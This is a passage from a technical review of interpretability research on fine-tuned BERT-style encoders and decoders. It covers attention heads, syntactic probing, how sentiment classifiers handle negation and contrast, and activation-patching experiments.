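- a mixture of vertical and diagonal;
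- block, where tokens attend within their own sentence in tasks with two sentences;
- heterogeneous, which covers everything else.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 plots by hand and trained a small image classifier to sort the rest. They expected grammar to show up mainly in the heterogeneous plots, which made up between 32% and 61% of the total, depending on the task. These are the plots that fit no other category, so the figures are upper limits on the share that reflects grammar.

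One study measured how much fine-tuning changed each attention head by running the same text through the pre-trained and fine-tuned models and calculating the cosine similarity between the head's two lists of attention weights. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. *DeformAr* (2025) uses the same comparison for a BERT model that finds names in text.

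Fine-tuning did not clearly shift attention toward grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much attention nouns, verbs, subjects, objects and 17 negation words received from the whole sentence. After fine-tuning on QNLI, some heads attended more to negation words, but these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP]. They report no such heads for SST-2. In the last layer of the SST-2 classifier, [CLS] attends most to [SEP]. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), if attention to [SEP] is a no-op, as Clark and colleagues proposed, then fine-tuning mainly teaches BERT what to ignore.

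Other studies found more meaningful changes. In *Attention Flows* (2020), a BERT fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases attended to the words that distinguish two sentences, unlike the pre-trained model. *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) reports that training on dependency parsing made BERT attend much less to punctuation. Both rely on plots of selected examples, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than averages. But averages can also mislead, because a head in which only the negated words attend to "not" would have low average attention to "not" over the whole sentence.

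### Accuracy on SST-2 and disabled heads

After Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, it classified 92% of the SST-2 validation sentences correctly. The pre-trained model scored 49.1% without fine-tuning, and a BERT with random starting weights reached 80.5% after the same training. The researchers concluded that the last two layers, which changed most, contain the task-specific features responsible for the improvement.

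The 49.1% doesn't support that conclusion very well. It is what guessing would give, presumably because the classifier on top still had random weights. Training only the classifier on a frozen BERT would have been a better comparison.

They also disabled heads in the fine-tuned models by giving every token the same weight, so that the head's output was a plain average of the value vectors. Michel and colleagues had instead set the output to zero. On every task, disabling certain heads improved the score. The largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on one task to 1.2 on another. On SST-2's 872 validation sentences, a gain of that size is one to ten sentences. It could easily be luck, since it is also the best result from 144 heads tested on the same data.

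On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head improved scores on average, a gain that can't be explained by selecting the heads whose removal helps most. But these are the two smallest datasets, with 5,800 and 2,700 examples, so their scores are noisy.

In pre-trained BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that link a word to the people or things involved in what it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head didn't lower accuracy on any of the tasks, which fits the redundancy found in earlier pruning studies. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* also reports that the heads that survive pruning differ between fine-tuning runs and aren't especially likely to be interpretable.

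### Heads that link words to a negation

In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) argued that if an attention pattern explains how a model handles some part of language, fine-tuning the model on a task that requires that part of language should strengthen the pattern. They tested this on negation scope, the words that a negation applies to. In "The acting was not bad, but the plot was thin", the scope of "not" includes "acting" and "bad" but not "plot" or "thin".

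They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. With the negation word at position n, the head's prediction for token i is

in scope if argmaxⱼ aᵢⱼ = n, otherwise out of scope

In other words, a token counts as in scope if it gives its largest attention weight to the negation word.

Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned BERT-base to label negation scope in 662 examples from Sherlock Holmes stories. Since any training might alter the attention heads, they also trained BERT on a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, with the labels "in scope" and "out of scope" assigned at random. They trained ten models on each task.

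| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word in scope | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
| Best fixed offset | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Head 8-4, pre-trained | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |
| Head 8-4, after control task | 65.0 | 47.5 | 53.1 |
| Head 8-4, after negation task | 82.3 | 58.6 | 67.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the best head's F1 is only three points higher than that of a rule that puts every word in the negation's scope, but its precision is more than twice as high. The same head was also the best on a second collection, made up of film, book and product reviews, so its performance is unlikely to be luck. In a regression, the true scope explained far more of the head's attention than distance to the negation did, so the head does not simply attend to nearby words.

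Training on negation raised the head's F1 by 14 points, while the control task left it almost unchanged. Averaged over all 144 heads, F1 rose from 9.0 to 11.1 after the negation task and stayed at 9.0 after the control task. The gains were largest in layers 6 to 10, and the heads with the highest initial F1 did not improve the most. RoBERTa-base showed a similar effect. In BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, the heads improved, but not significantly more than after the control task, so these models may represent negation differently.

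This is good evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen BERT-base's links between words and negations. It doesn't show that the model depends on head 8-4, because the F1 of 92.8 is for the whole model and Zhao and Bethard didn't disable any heads. Their training was also unusually favourable to this result, because they put special marks around each negation word and made up to 50 passes over the data. Fine-tuning on SST-2 trains the model only to predict the sentence's sentiment label, so it may not strengthen these links at all.

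### Which layers change

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) examines BERT's vectors instead of its attention. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing, but not on sentiment.

One study compared BERT's layers before and after fine-tuning using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It calculated the cosine between every pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the two sets of cosines. After training on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with its pre-trained version. The SQuAD model began to differ from the pre-trained model after layer 7, and the parsing model as early as layer 4 or 5.

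A high correlation can still hide an important change, as an invented example shows.

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| good – great | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| good – dull | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| great – dull | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.80, although "dull" has moved far from the positive words, as a sentiment classifier needs. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, similarly found on five tasks that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving the spatial arrangement of the examples.

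Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers during fine-tuning to find out which changes were necessary. On MNLI, accuracy fell only slightly as long as the last two layers could change. On SQuAD, performance fell significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing needed more trainable layers. This is better evidence for the importance of the top layers than Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison of attention weights, because it measures the effect on task performance.

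The vectors also changed more for text from the fine-tuning task than for Wikipedia sentences. A researcher who tests a film-review classifier on newspaper sentences may therefore underestimate how much fine-tuning changed its vectors for reviews.

### Grammatical information after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues used edge probing to check how much linguistic information was left after fine-tuning. The probe could draw on every layer. The table gives the F1 score for pre-trained BERT and the change in points for the other models.

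| Property | Pre-trained BERT | Random BERT | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Type of dependency link | 95.5 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

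Most of the drops in score are close to the 0.7 points by which scores vary between fine-tuning runs, and all are far smaller than the gap between a trained BERT and one with random weights. Merchant and colleagues call fine-tuning a "conservative process", but add that the models may still ignore the information they retain and rely on shortcuts.

Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks, saved 30 versions of the model during each run, and trained a new structural probe on layer 7 of each version. They chose layer 7 because Hewitt and Manning had recovered syntax trees best from it.

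The share of syntactic links recovered (UUAS) rose quickly when BERT was fine-tuned for parsing. It fell slightly for paraphrase recognition and somewhat more for question answering. For semantic role labelling (who did what to whom), it dropped by about 12 points early in fine-tuning and then kept falling. Part-of-speech tagging also caused a large loss. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues suggest that a tagger does not need the syntax tree, because most words have a preferred part of speech and the neighbouring words usually resolve the rest.

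The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both fine-tuned BERT on parsing and question answering. In both, parsing improved the structural probe's results, while question answering lowered UUAS but had little effect on the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. Merchant and colleagues reported the drop in UUAS in the first version of their paper. The largest losses in the other study came from fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging and semantic role labelling, which Merchant and colleagues didn't use.

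UUAS is more sensitive than the rank correlation because a small error in one distance can replace a correct link with a wrong one. A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs but only 19 links, so the correlation, which covers all pairs, may hardly change when several links are lost. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues say syntax is preserved in the semantic tasks, which fits the correlation but not the 12-point drop in UUAS.

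### Word order after training on film reviews

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, included SST-2. They trained linear probes to detect three kinds of altered sentence: those with two neighbouring words swapped, a noun or verb replaced, or the order of two clauses reversed. Each probe used either the [CLS] vector or the average of all the token vectors.

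The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. For comparison, it includes models fine-tuned on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Alteration | Vector | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | BERT, CoLA | RoBERTa, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | [CLS] | −4.63 | −7.22 | +4.73 | +5.35 |
| | Average | −3.24 | −4.87 | +1.45 | +1.74 |
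| Noun or verb replaced | [CLS] | −1.28 | −2.40 | +0.26 | +1.05 |
| | Average | −1.09 | −3.61 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| Clauses reversed | [CLS] | −1.15 | −0.63 | +1.90 | +1.84 |
| | Average | −0.85 | −3.83 | +0.29 | +0.02 |

Much of the word-order information in BERT fine-tuned on CoLA was evidently already in the pre-trained model, and fine-tuning made more of it available in the [CLS] vector, which the classifier uses. Most of the gain from fine-tuning disappears when the probe uses the average vector instead, and the improved [CLS] vector was not significantly better than the pre-trained model's average vector.

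Mosbach and colleagues looked for a matching change in attention by calculating its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the attention weight from [CLS] to token i. With four tokens and natural logarithms, equal weights give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA in the usual way sharply raised the entropy in the last three layers, so [CLS] spread its attention over more of the sentence. When the classifier used the average vector instead, the entropy hardly changed. A probe's accuracy can therefore rise because information has moved between tokens, even if the model has not learned any more grammar.

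The losses after SST-2 need another explanation, since they appear with both kinds of vector. They make sense given how little SST-2 depends on word order. The training also doesn't directly push the last layer to preserve information outside [CLS], because the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector. But Yu and Ettinger found that sentiment training also brought some of BERT's phrase vectors closer to human judgements of similarity.

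### Lost information or information that is harder to find

A probe's accuracy can drop after fine-tuning even if the model has lost no information. Suppose one number in a vector is 1 for normal sentences and −1 for sentences with swapped words. A linear probe can separate them perfectly. If fine-tuning changes the number to 0 for the swapped sentences, and to either 1 or −1 for the normal ones, no single cut-off can be right more than 75% of the time. But a probe that ignored the minus sign would still be right every time.

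Pimentel and colleagues argue that the vectors as a whole lose information about syntax only if different sentences get identical vectors. The probing studies measure how easily a particular probe can extract that information, and their probes differ a great deal.

| Study | What the probe could use | Type of probe | Largest loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and colleagues, edge probing | All layers | Small neural network | 2.9 points (SQuAD) |
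| Pérez-Mayos and colleagues | Word vectors from layer 7 | Linear map to tree distances | Over 12 points (semantic roles) |
| Mosbach and colleagues, SST-2 | One vector from one layer | Linear classifier | 7.2 points (RoBERTa, swapped words) |

Fine-tuning seems to remove less information when the probe has more freedom. The tasks and properties also differ, so this comparison can't prove that the probes cause the difference, but we would expect this pattern if most of the information were still present in a form that is harder to extract. Merchant and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring description length, which reflects how hard a property is to extract. They found little change, except that fine-tuning on parsing made dependency links easier to learn. They didn't measure this for a sentiment model, so we don't know how much harder word order is to extract after training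 on SST-2.

Mosbach and colleagues also attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned models. Its predictions got worse, more after fine-tuning on SST-2 than on CoLA, and restoring the last few pre-trained layers reversed much of the decline. This confirms that the top layers had changed, but it can't show a loss of linguistic knowledge either, because the prediction layer was trained on the pre-trained model's vectors.

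Mosbach and colleagues' results show why lower scores after fine-tuning don't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. Some researchers still interpret them that way. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), for example, compares a fine-tuned multilingual encoder with probes on the frozen one, and interprets worse results after fine-tuning as a sign that training disrupted structural knowledge.

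### Newer encoders

All these comparisons of syntax and word order used BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, so they may not apply to ModernBERT or DeBERTa-v3. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) still describes the effects of fine-tuning as task-dependent and concentrated in the upper layers, and it applies the same before-and-after comparison to chemical language models.

*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) offers indirect evidence by comparing French ModernBERT encoders pre-trained on random text samples with encoders pre-trained on samples chosen for their diversity. The diverse samples gave better results when only the classifier was trained, but there was no clear difference after full fine-tuning. A probe on a frozen encoder may therefore reveal differences that no longer matter once the whole model is fine-tuned.

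*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much fine-tuning changes attention and vectors in each layer with which components the output depends on, for tasks that include sentiment classification. Kovaleva and colleagues' claim about BERT's last two layers needs the same check on SST-2, because the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones that determine the classification.

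## How fine-tuned sentiment models handle negation and contrast

A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews correctly classifies most short negations, such as "not bad". A model that only adds up the sentiment of single words could not do this. BERT often fails when the negation is far from the word it affects or comes at the end of the sentence. RoBERTa makes far fewer of these mistakes. Most experiments that trace how negation changes sentiment inside a network have used GPT-2 and other decoders, so it is less clear how BERT handles negation internally.

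### What three kinds of model predict

The simplest sentiment model looks up each word's score in a list and adds up the scores. Suppose "good" and "interesting" score +2, "bad" scores −2 and every other word scores 0. A second model has a local negation rule, which reverses the score of any word up to three words after a negation. A third, compositional model works up the syntax tree, applying "not" to the phrase it modifies and giving more weight to what follows "but".

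| Text | Word list | Local rule | Compositional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | positive | negative | negative |
| not bad | negative | positive | mildly positive |
| good, but too long | positive | positive | leaning negative |
| I don't think it is a particularly interesting film | positive | positive | negative |
| not only good but moving | positive | negative | positive |

"Not bad" is a better test of how a model handles negation than "not good". A word list that scored "not" as −3 would get "not good" right, but it would rate "not bad" as worse than "bad".

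Reversing the sign is also too crude, as the treebank's ratings of "not terrible" show. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) found that negations change a word's sentiment more than modal verbs or degree adverbs do, and that modifiers of the same kind differ in their effects. For phrases that combine a positive and a negative word, such as "happy tears", *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (2018) reports that neither the last word nor the most strongly charged word is a good predictor of the phrase's sentiment. A compositional model with handwritten rules therefore needs many of them. The grammar in *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) has 11 labels, including "negator" and "low positive", and 62 rules for combining them.

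### Errors that remain in ordinary test sets

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained BERT, two recurrent networks and a bag-of-words model on six collections of English sentences, including SST, and kept the test sentences that all four got wrong. They removed sentences with faulty labels, which left 836. They tagged 185 of these as mixed in sentiment, 132 as containing idioms, 97 as containing negation and 58 as sarcastic or ironic. Nearly a third of the mixed sentences have a "but" clause.

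To judge from the counts how hard negation is, we also need to know how common it is in the sentences the classifiers got right. Barnes and colleagues therefore compared correctly and incorrectly classified sentences that contain a negation. The distance between the negation and the sentiment word was nearly the same, at 2.5 words in the correct group and 2.7 in the incorrect one. The main difference was how often the negation affected the sentiment word. It doesn't in "I had not heard of this director, but the film is wonderful", for example. Such negations made up 80% of the correct group but only 25% of the incorrect one. Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations, which works well on text where most negations are irrelevant.

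They also tested whether training on SST's phrase labels helps. A BERT model trained on 155,019 labelled phrases correctly classified 38.6% of the difficult sentences with negation, compared with 23.9% for one trained on 8,544 full sentences. Across all the difficult sentences, training on phrases raised accuracy from 23.0% to 31.1%.

The choice of sentences explains part of this gain. Of the 836, 361 are from SST, and the sentence-trained BERT got all of those wrong by definition, so another model could not do worse on them. Getting 68 of the 361 right would produce the whole overall gain. The gain on negation is nearly twice as large, which suggests that phrase labels help with it, but measuring how much would require a comparison without the SST sentences.

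### Tests written for negation and contrast

Ordinary reviews contain too few difficult negations to properly test how models handle them, so *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses sentences generated from templates. Its method, CheckList, borrows from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a model should have and writes many simple cases for each. The paper tests BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both fine-tuned on SST-2, with sentences about air travel.

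| What the sentence tests | Example | BERT wrong (%) | RoBERTa wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word without negation | That cabin crew is extraordinary. | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative word | The food is not poor. | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Words between negation and positive word | I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 74.0 | 30.2 |
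| Past and present opinion | I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Other people's opinion and the author's | Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty. | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Question answered "no" | Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 55.4 | 54.8 |

Neither model works like a word list, which would get every sentence like "The food is not poor" wrong. BERT's results look more like the local rule's. It usually handles a negation right before the sentiment word, but it fails on most sentences where the negation comes last or where a long insertion follows it. RoBERTa has the same basic design and handles nearly all the final negations, so BERT's failures don't show that the design prevents a model from handling distant negation. Both models also learned from the same labelled reviews, so RoBERTa's advantage probably comes from its pre-training.

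Both models still have difficulty with contrast. In the examples that contrast past opinions with present ones, or other people's opinions with the author's, the second clause always decides the sentiment. A rule that ignored everything before "but" or "although" would get those examples right, yet RoBERTa was wrong on 30% of the ones involving other people's opinions.

The models may fail on questions answered "no" because they treat "no" as just another negative word. A model that did this would get "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." right and "Do I think this company is bad? No." wrong. If the two kinds of question were equally common, it would fail half the time, close to the 55% that Ribeiro and colleagues found. When the answer was "yes", the models were wrong less than 4% of the time.

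They also report very high failure rates on negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but these are weak evidence that the models mishandle negation. SST-2 has no neutral label, and BERT was also wrong on 94.6% of neutral sentences without a negation.

BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%, only about a point below their overall accuracy. Barnes and colleagues' finding helps reconcile this with the template results, since a model can do well on real reviews by ignoring negations that don't matter. The insensitivity of SST-2 classifiers to shuffled words also supports this explanation. However, a template produces many near-copies of one sentence, so a single weakness can cause an 80% failure rate even if such sentences are rare in practice.

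### Phrases whose sentiment departs from their parts

Even a perfect set of rules for "not" and "but" would miss some sentiment. "All the excitement of eating oatmeal" contains a positive word and no negation, but it isn't praise. *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (2023) cites an early description of sentiment as "quasi-compositional", meaning that the sentiment of a phrase usually follows from the sentiment of its parts, with exceptions.

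Dankers and Lucas (2023), in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, measured the size of these exceptions for 259 phrases from SST. They split each phrase into two parts, A and B, and replaced one part at a time with others of the same grammatical type and similar sentiment. People rated all the combinations on a seven-point scale, which runs from 0 to 6 in the published examples. The rating for part A is

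r_A = s(AB) − ⅓ [s(A₁B) + s(A₂B) + s(A₃B)]

where s is the average human rating and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the replacements. The rating for B works the same way, and one version of the measure keeps the larger of the two. People gave the oatmeal phrase 2.00, while the comparison phrases averaged 5.00, so its rating is −3.00.

For 192 of the 259 phrases, the difference was at most one point, so most of the sentiment in these phrases follows from their parts. The largest differences tended to involve figurative language or a mix of positive and negative parts. Three people rated each phrase and agreed only moderately, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

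RoBERTa-large rated the oatmeal phrase 2.33, close to the human rating. It rated "a nearly terminal case of the cutes" 2.00, far below the human rating of 5.33. Its F1 score was 0.47 on all 259 phrases and 0.37 on the 67 whose sentiment differed most from that of their parts. Unreliable labels could explain some of that drop, because choosing the phrases with the most extreme ratings also selects those with the largest rating errors.

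Dankers and Lucas acknowledge that their definition is narrow because it treats the contribution of "eating oatmeal" as a single number for sentiment. A model that also represents oatmeal as bland could derive the sarcasm from the parts, and in that sense the phrase would be compositional.

Mustafin (2025), in *Pragmatic Perspective on Assessing Implicit Meaning Interpretation in Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested whether four fine-tuned models (a BERT, a DistilBERT and two RoBERTas) use background knowledge. All four labelled "The car engine is barely louder than a fridge" negative, although a quiet engine is a good thing. In a sentence about a pencil sharpener that "only" broke or ate some number of pencil tips, changing the number hardly affected the labels. The models seem to respond more to expressions such as "barely louder than" than to the situation the sentence describes. Mustafin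 presents the few dozen hand-made sentences as illustrations, not as a measure of how often the models fail.

### Attention to sentiment words

The behavioural tests do not show how a model arrives at its answers. Attention is one source of evidence about what happens inside BERT. In *Does BERT look at sentiment lexicon?*, Razova, Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov (2021) fine-tuned RuBERT, a Russian BERT, on several sentiment datasets and compared the attention weights on sentiment words with those on neutral words. On average, three quarters of the heads gave significantly more attention to sentiment words.

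We would expect this result from all three kinds of model in the first table, because the word "good" matters in "The film was not good" whether the model adds up word scores, reverses the score of "good" or combines phrases. Researchers would have to examine how "good" and "not" interact to tell the three apart. A statistically significant difference can also be small.

*Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) traced attention back through several layers to the input words, which addresses one weakness of raw weights. It then averaged each word's result over all test texts and compared the averages with a dictionary of emotional ratings. These averages hide the effect of context, however, because the value for "good" also includes its uses in "not good".

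The negation-scope heads that Zhao and Bethard found in BERT-base are more specific evidence, but they didn't test these heads in a sentiment classifier.

### Adding phrase structure to BERT

If BERT already combined sentiment well, giving it a syntax tree should make little difference. Yin, Meng and Chang (2020), in *SentiBERT*, added a tree to BERT in three steps:

1. BERT produces a contextual vector for each token.
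2. For each phrase in the tree, an attention layer combines the vectors of its tokens into a phrase vector v.
3. A second attention layer combines each phrase with the two smaller phrases it consists of.

The third step calculates

f = r_P v_P + r_L v_L + r_R v_R

where P is the phrase, L and R are its left and right parts, and the weights r are positive and sum to 1. For "not really funny", the parts are "not" and "really funny". A weighted average can't turn a positive vector into its opposite, so the reversal has to come either from BERT's contextual vectors or from the feed-forward network that follows. The model then predicts the sentiment of every phrase, and training compares these predictions with SST's phrase labels.

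The table shows accuracy on five-class sentiment and on SST-2. "Average" means the model represents a phrase or sentence by the average of its token vectors.

| Model | All phrases (%) | Full sentences (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree layers without BERT | 61.04 | 50.31 | 86.57 |
| BERT, average | 64.53 | 50.68 | 92.33 |
| SentiBERT | 68.31 | 56.10 | 92.78 |
| RoBERTa, average | 67.73 | 56.34 | – |
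| SentiBERT built on RoBERTa | 68.98 | 56.87 | 94.72 |

SentiBERT's advantage over BERT with averaged vectors is greatest where sentiment changes within the parse tree. SentiBERT was about 15 points more accurate when a phrase's sentiment differed from that of both its parts. The gap also grew with the number of negation words in the sentence. Averaging BERT's vectors evidently doesn't give a classifier everything it needs to combine the sentiment of a phrase's parts.

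But the tree helps a better encoder much less. On full sentences, it raised BERT's accuracy by 5.4 points and RoBERTa's by only 0.5. This matches the template tests, where RoBERTa handled most of the negations that BERT got wrong. On SST-2, SentiBERT classified about three or four more of the 872 sentences correctly than ordinary BERT, which scored 92.39%.

SentiBERT also has extra layers that BERT with averaging lacks, so syntax may not explain all of its advantage. Yin and colleagues report that SentiBERT did better than a version without the third step. Replacing the correct trees with random ones, as Jawahar and colleagues did for [CLS] vectors, would be a stricter test.

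### How activation patching works

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal vector affects the output by copying it from one sentence to another. It needs two sentences with the same number of tokens, such as "The film was very good" and "The film was not good". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the first sentence, the donor, and save its internal vectors.
2. Run the model on the second sentence, the recipient, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the donor's.
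3. Let the remaining layers run and measure how far the output moves towards the donor's.

If D is the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative", the effect of the patch is

effect = (D_patched − D_recipient) / (D_donor − D_recipient)

Suppose D is 3 for the donor, −3 for the recipient and 1.5 after patching. The effect is then 4.5/6, or 75%, so the copied vector carries much of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Patching, unlike deletion, inserts a vector that the model itself produced. But combining vectors from two sentences can still create a state that never occurs in normal use.

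Directional patching copies only one component of the vector. If h is the recipient's vector, g the donor's and d a direction of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (h · d) d + (g · d) d

With h = (−2, 5), g = (3, 1) and d = (1, 0), the result is (3, 5). Only the first number of h changes, so researchers can test whether the direction d represents sentiment.

### A sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

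In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) used these methods on decoders, mainly GPT-2 and the Pythia models. They looked for a sentiment direction in simple reviews that differed only in whether their adjective and verb were positive or negative. Several methods gave nearly the same direction, including one that sorts the adjectives' vectors into two clusters and takes the line between their centres.

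They then tested the direction on phrases from SST. Patching along it changed a Pythia model's classification in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. They also removed the direction from a larger Pythia model, using sentences that the model had classified correctly and that contained at least one comma.

| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| A random direction, at all tokens | over 99 |
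| The sentiment direction, at all tokens | 62 |
| The sentiment direction, at commas only | 82 |
| All information specific to the sentence, at commas only | 81 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model's classifications depend heavily on this one direction. Removing it at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, caused nearly half of the loss in accuracy. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the models gather a clause's sentiment at the punctuation mark that ends it and use it from there later.

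The researchers also followed the sentiment direction through the layers of GPT-2 small for text with negations, including "You never fail." The vector at "fail" was on the negative side in the first layers and on the positive side a few layers later. The sign changed in at least 26 of 27 examples. We would expect this if the network combines "never" and "fail" into a new vector at the position of "fail". The evidence is weaker than for SST because the researchers only observed the vectors and didn't patch them. A local negation rule would produce the same change in such short sentences.

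### Negation in GPT-2 and Llama

Other studies have tried to locate the layers that handle negation, with conflicting results. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched all 12 layers of GPT-2 and measured the effect with a sentiment probe on the last layer. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had the strongest effect in the first four layers, at that word's position. In a second test with 8,000 sentence pairs, simple negation, sarcasm and several other changes had their strongest effect in the last layer. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 first detects word sentiment and later adjusts it to the context.

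The second test doesn't support this division well. Some of its pairs also only swap one sentiment word for another, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and their effect peaked in the last layer too. The method may favour late layers. If the patch includes the vector that the probe reads, patching the last layer gives the probe the donor's vector, regardless of where the network combined the words.

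Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied the same model but located negation in a few heads in layers 4 to 6. They measured next-word predictions, not sentiment, with the score

NES = log P(t | affirmative text) − log P(t | negated text)

where t is the same next word in both cases. They treat a positive score as a failure. That seems backwards for true statements. A model that understands negation should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which makes the score positive.

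Disabling the heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a separate set of natural sentences. The heads therefore influence how GPT-2 responds to negation, but it's unclear whether they help or hinder the model. The two GPT-2 studies don't establish where the model handles negation, and neither result is a good guide to which layers handle it in BERT.

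The most detailed account of negation is of larger decoder models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two possible mechanisms, using 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the negation. In suppression, the model starts with animals as candidate answers and lowers the scores of amphibians. In construction, it forms a vector for "not an amphibian" that raises the scores of other animals, such as mammals.

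Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do both, but they rely more on construction. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Heads in the middle layers then carry a combined vector to the end of the prompt, where it promotes suitable answers.

The models still often answered wrongly. Llama preferred the right answer for only 50.5% of the negated prompts, although adding the negation shifted its scores in the right direction in 97.4% of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated one, such as "frog" for "amphibian". Restricting attention in those layers to the current token and the first token raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%, though this figure may be slightly optimistic because it is the best result from several starting layers. A wrong answer therefore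 doesn't prove that a model failed to represent the negation.

A model may also make errors because it detects a negation but not which words it applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten solved examples of each task, such as finding the negation word or its scope (the words it applies to), using sentences from reviews. They then condensed the examples into a vector and added it to the model's internal state for a new sentence. With these vectors, the models found the negation word in 80% to 90% of the cases they could solve from the full examples. For scope, the figure was at most about 50%. This may be partly because the scope tasks often required several words as output.

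### What to test in BERT

Some of these mechanisms could well exist in BERT. Its heads can link a negated word to "not", which is the first step in Llama, and its layers can then change the negated word's vector. But unlike in a decoder such as Llama, later words in BERT can affect the vectors of earlier ones, so in "The film looked bad, but it was not", the vector at "bad" can reflect the negation. A BERT classifier also predicts sentiment from the vector at [CLS], which can attend to every word directly, so storing sentiment at commas may be less necessary.

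Hatua recommends repeating the patching experiments on BERT and RoBERTa. A suitable pair for an SST-2 classifier is "The film was not bad" as the donor and "The film was very bad" as the recipient. The result would show where the classifier combines the two words:

- If it combines them at the position of "bad", then from some layer onwards, copying the vector at "bad" should make the verdict more positive, and copying the vector at "not" should have little effect.
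- If [CLS] collects information from the two words separately, copying the vector at "bad" should have little effect in any layer, and the position of "not" should remain important until [CLS] has read it.

As a control, researchers could use "not long, just bad" and "very long, just bad". Here the negation doesn't apply to "bad", so copying the vector at "bad" should not make the verdict more positive.

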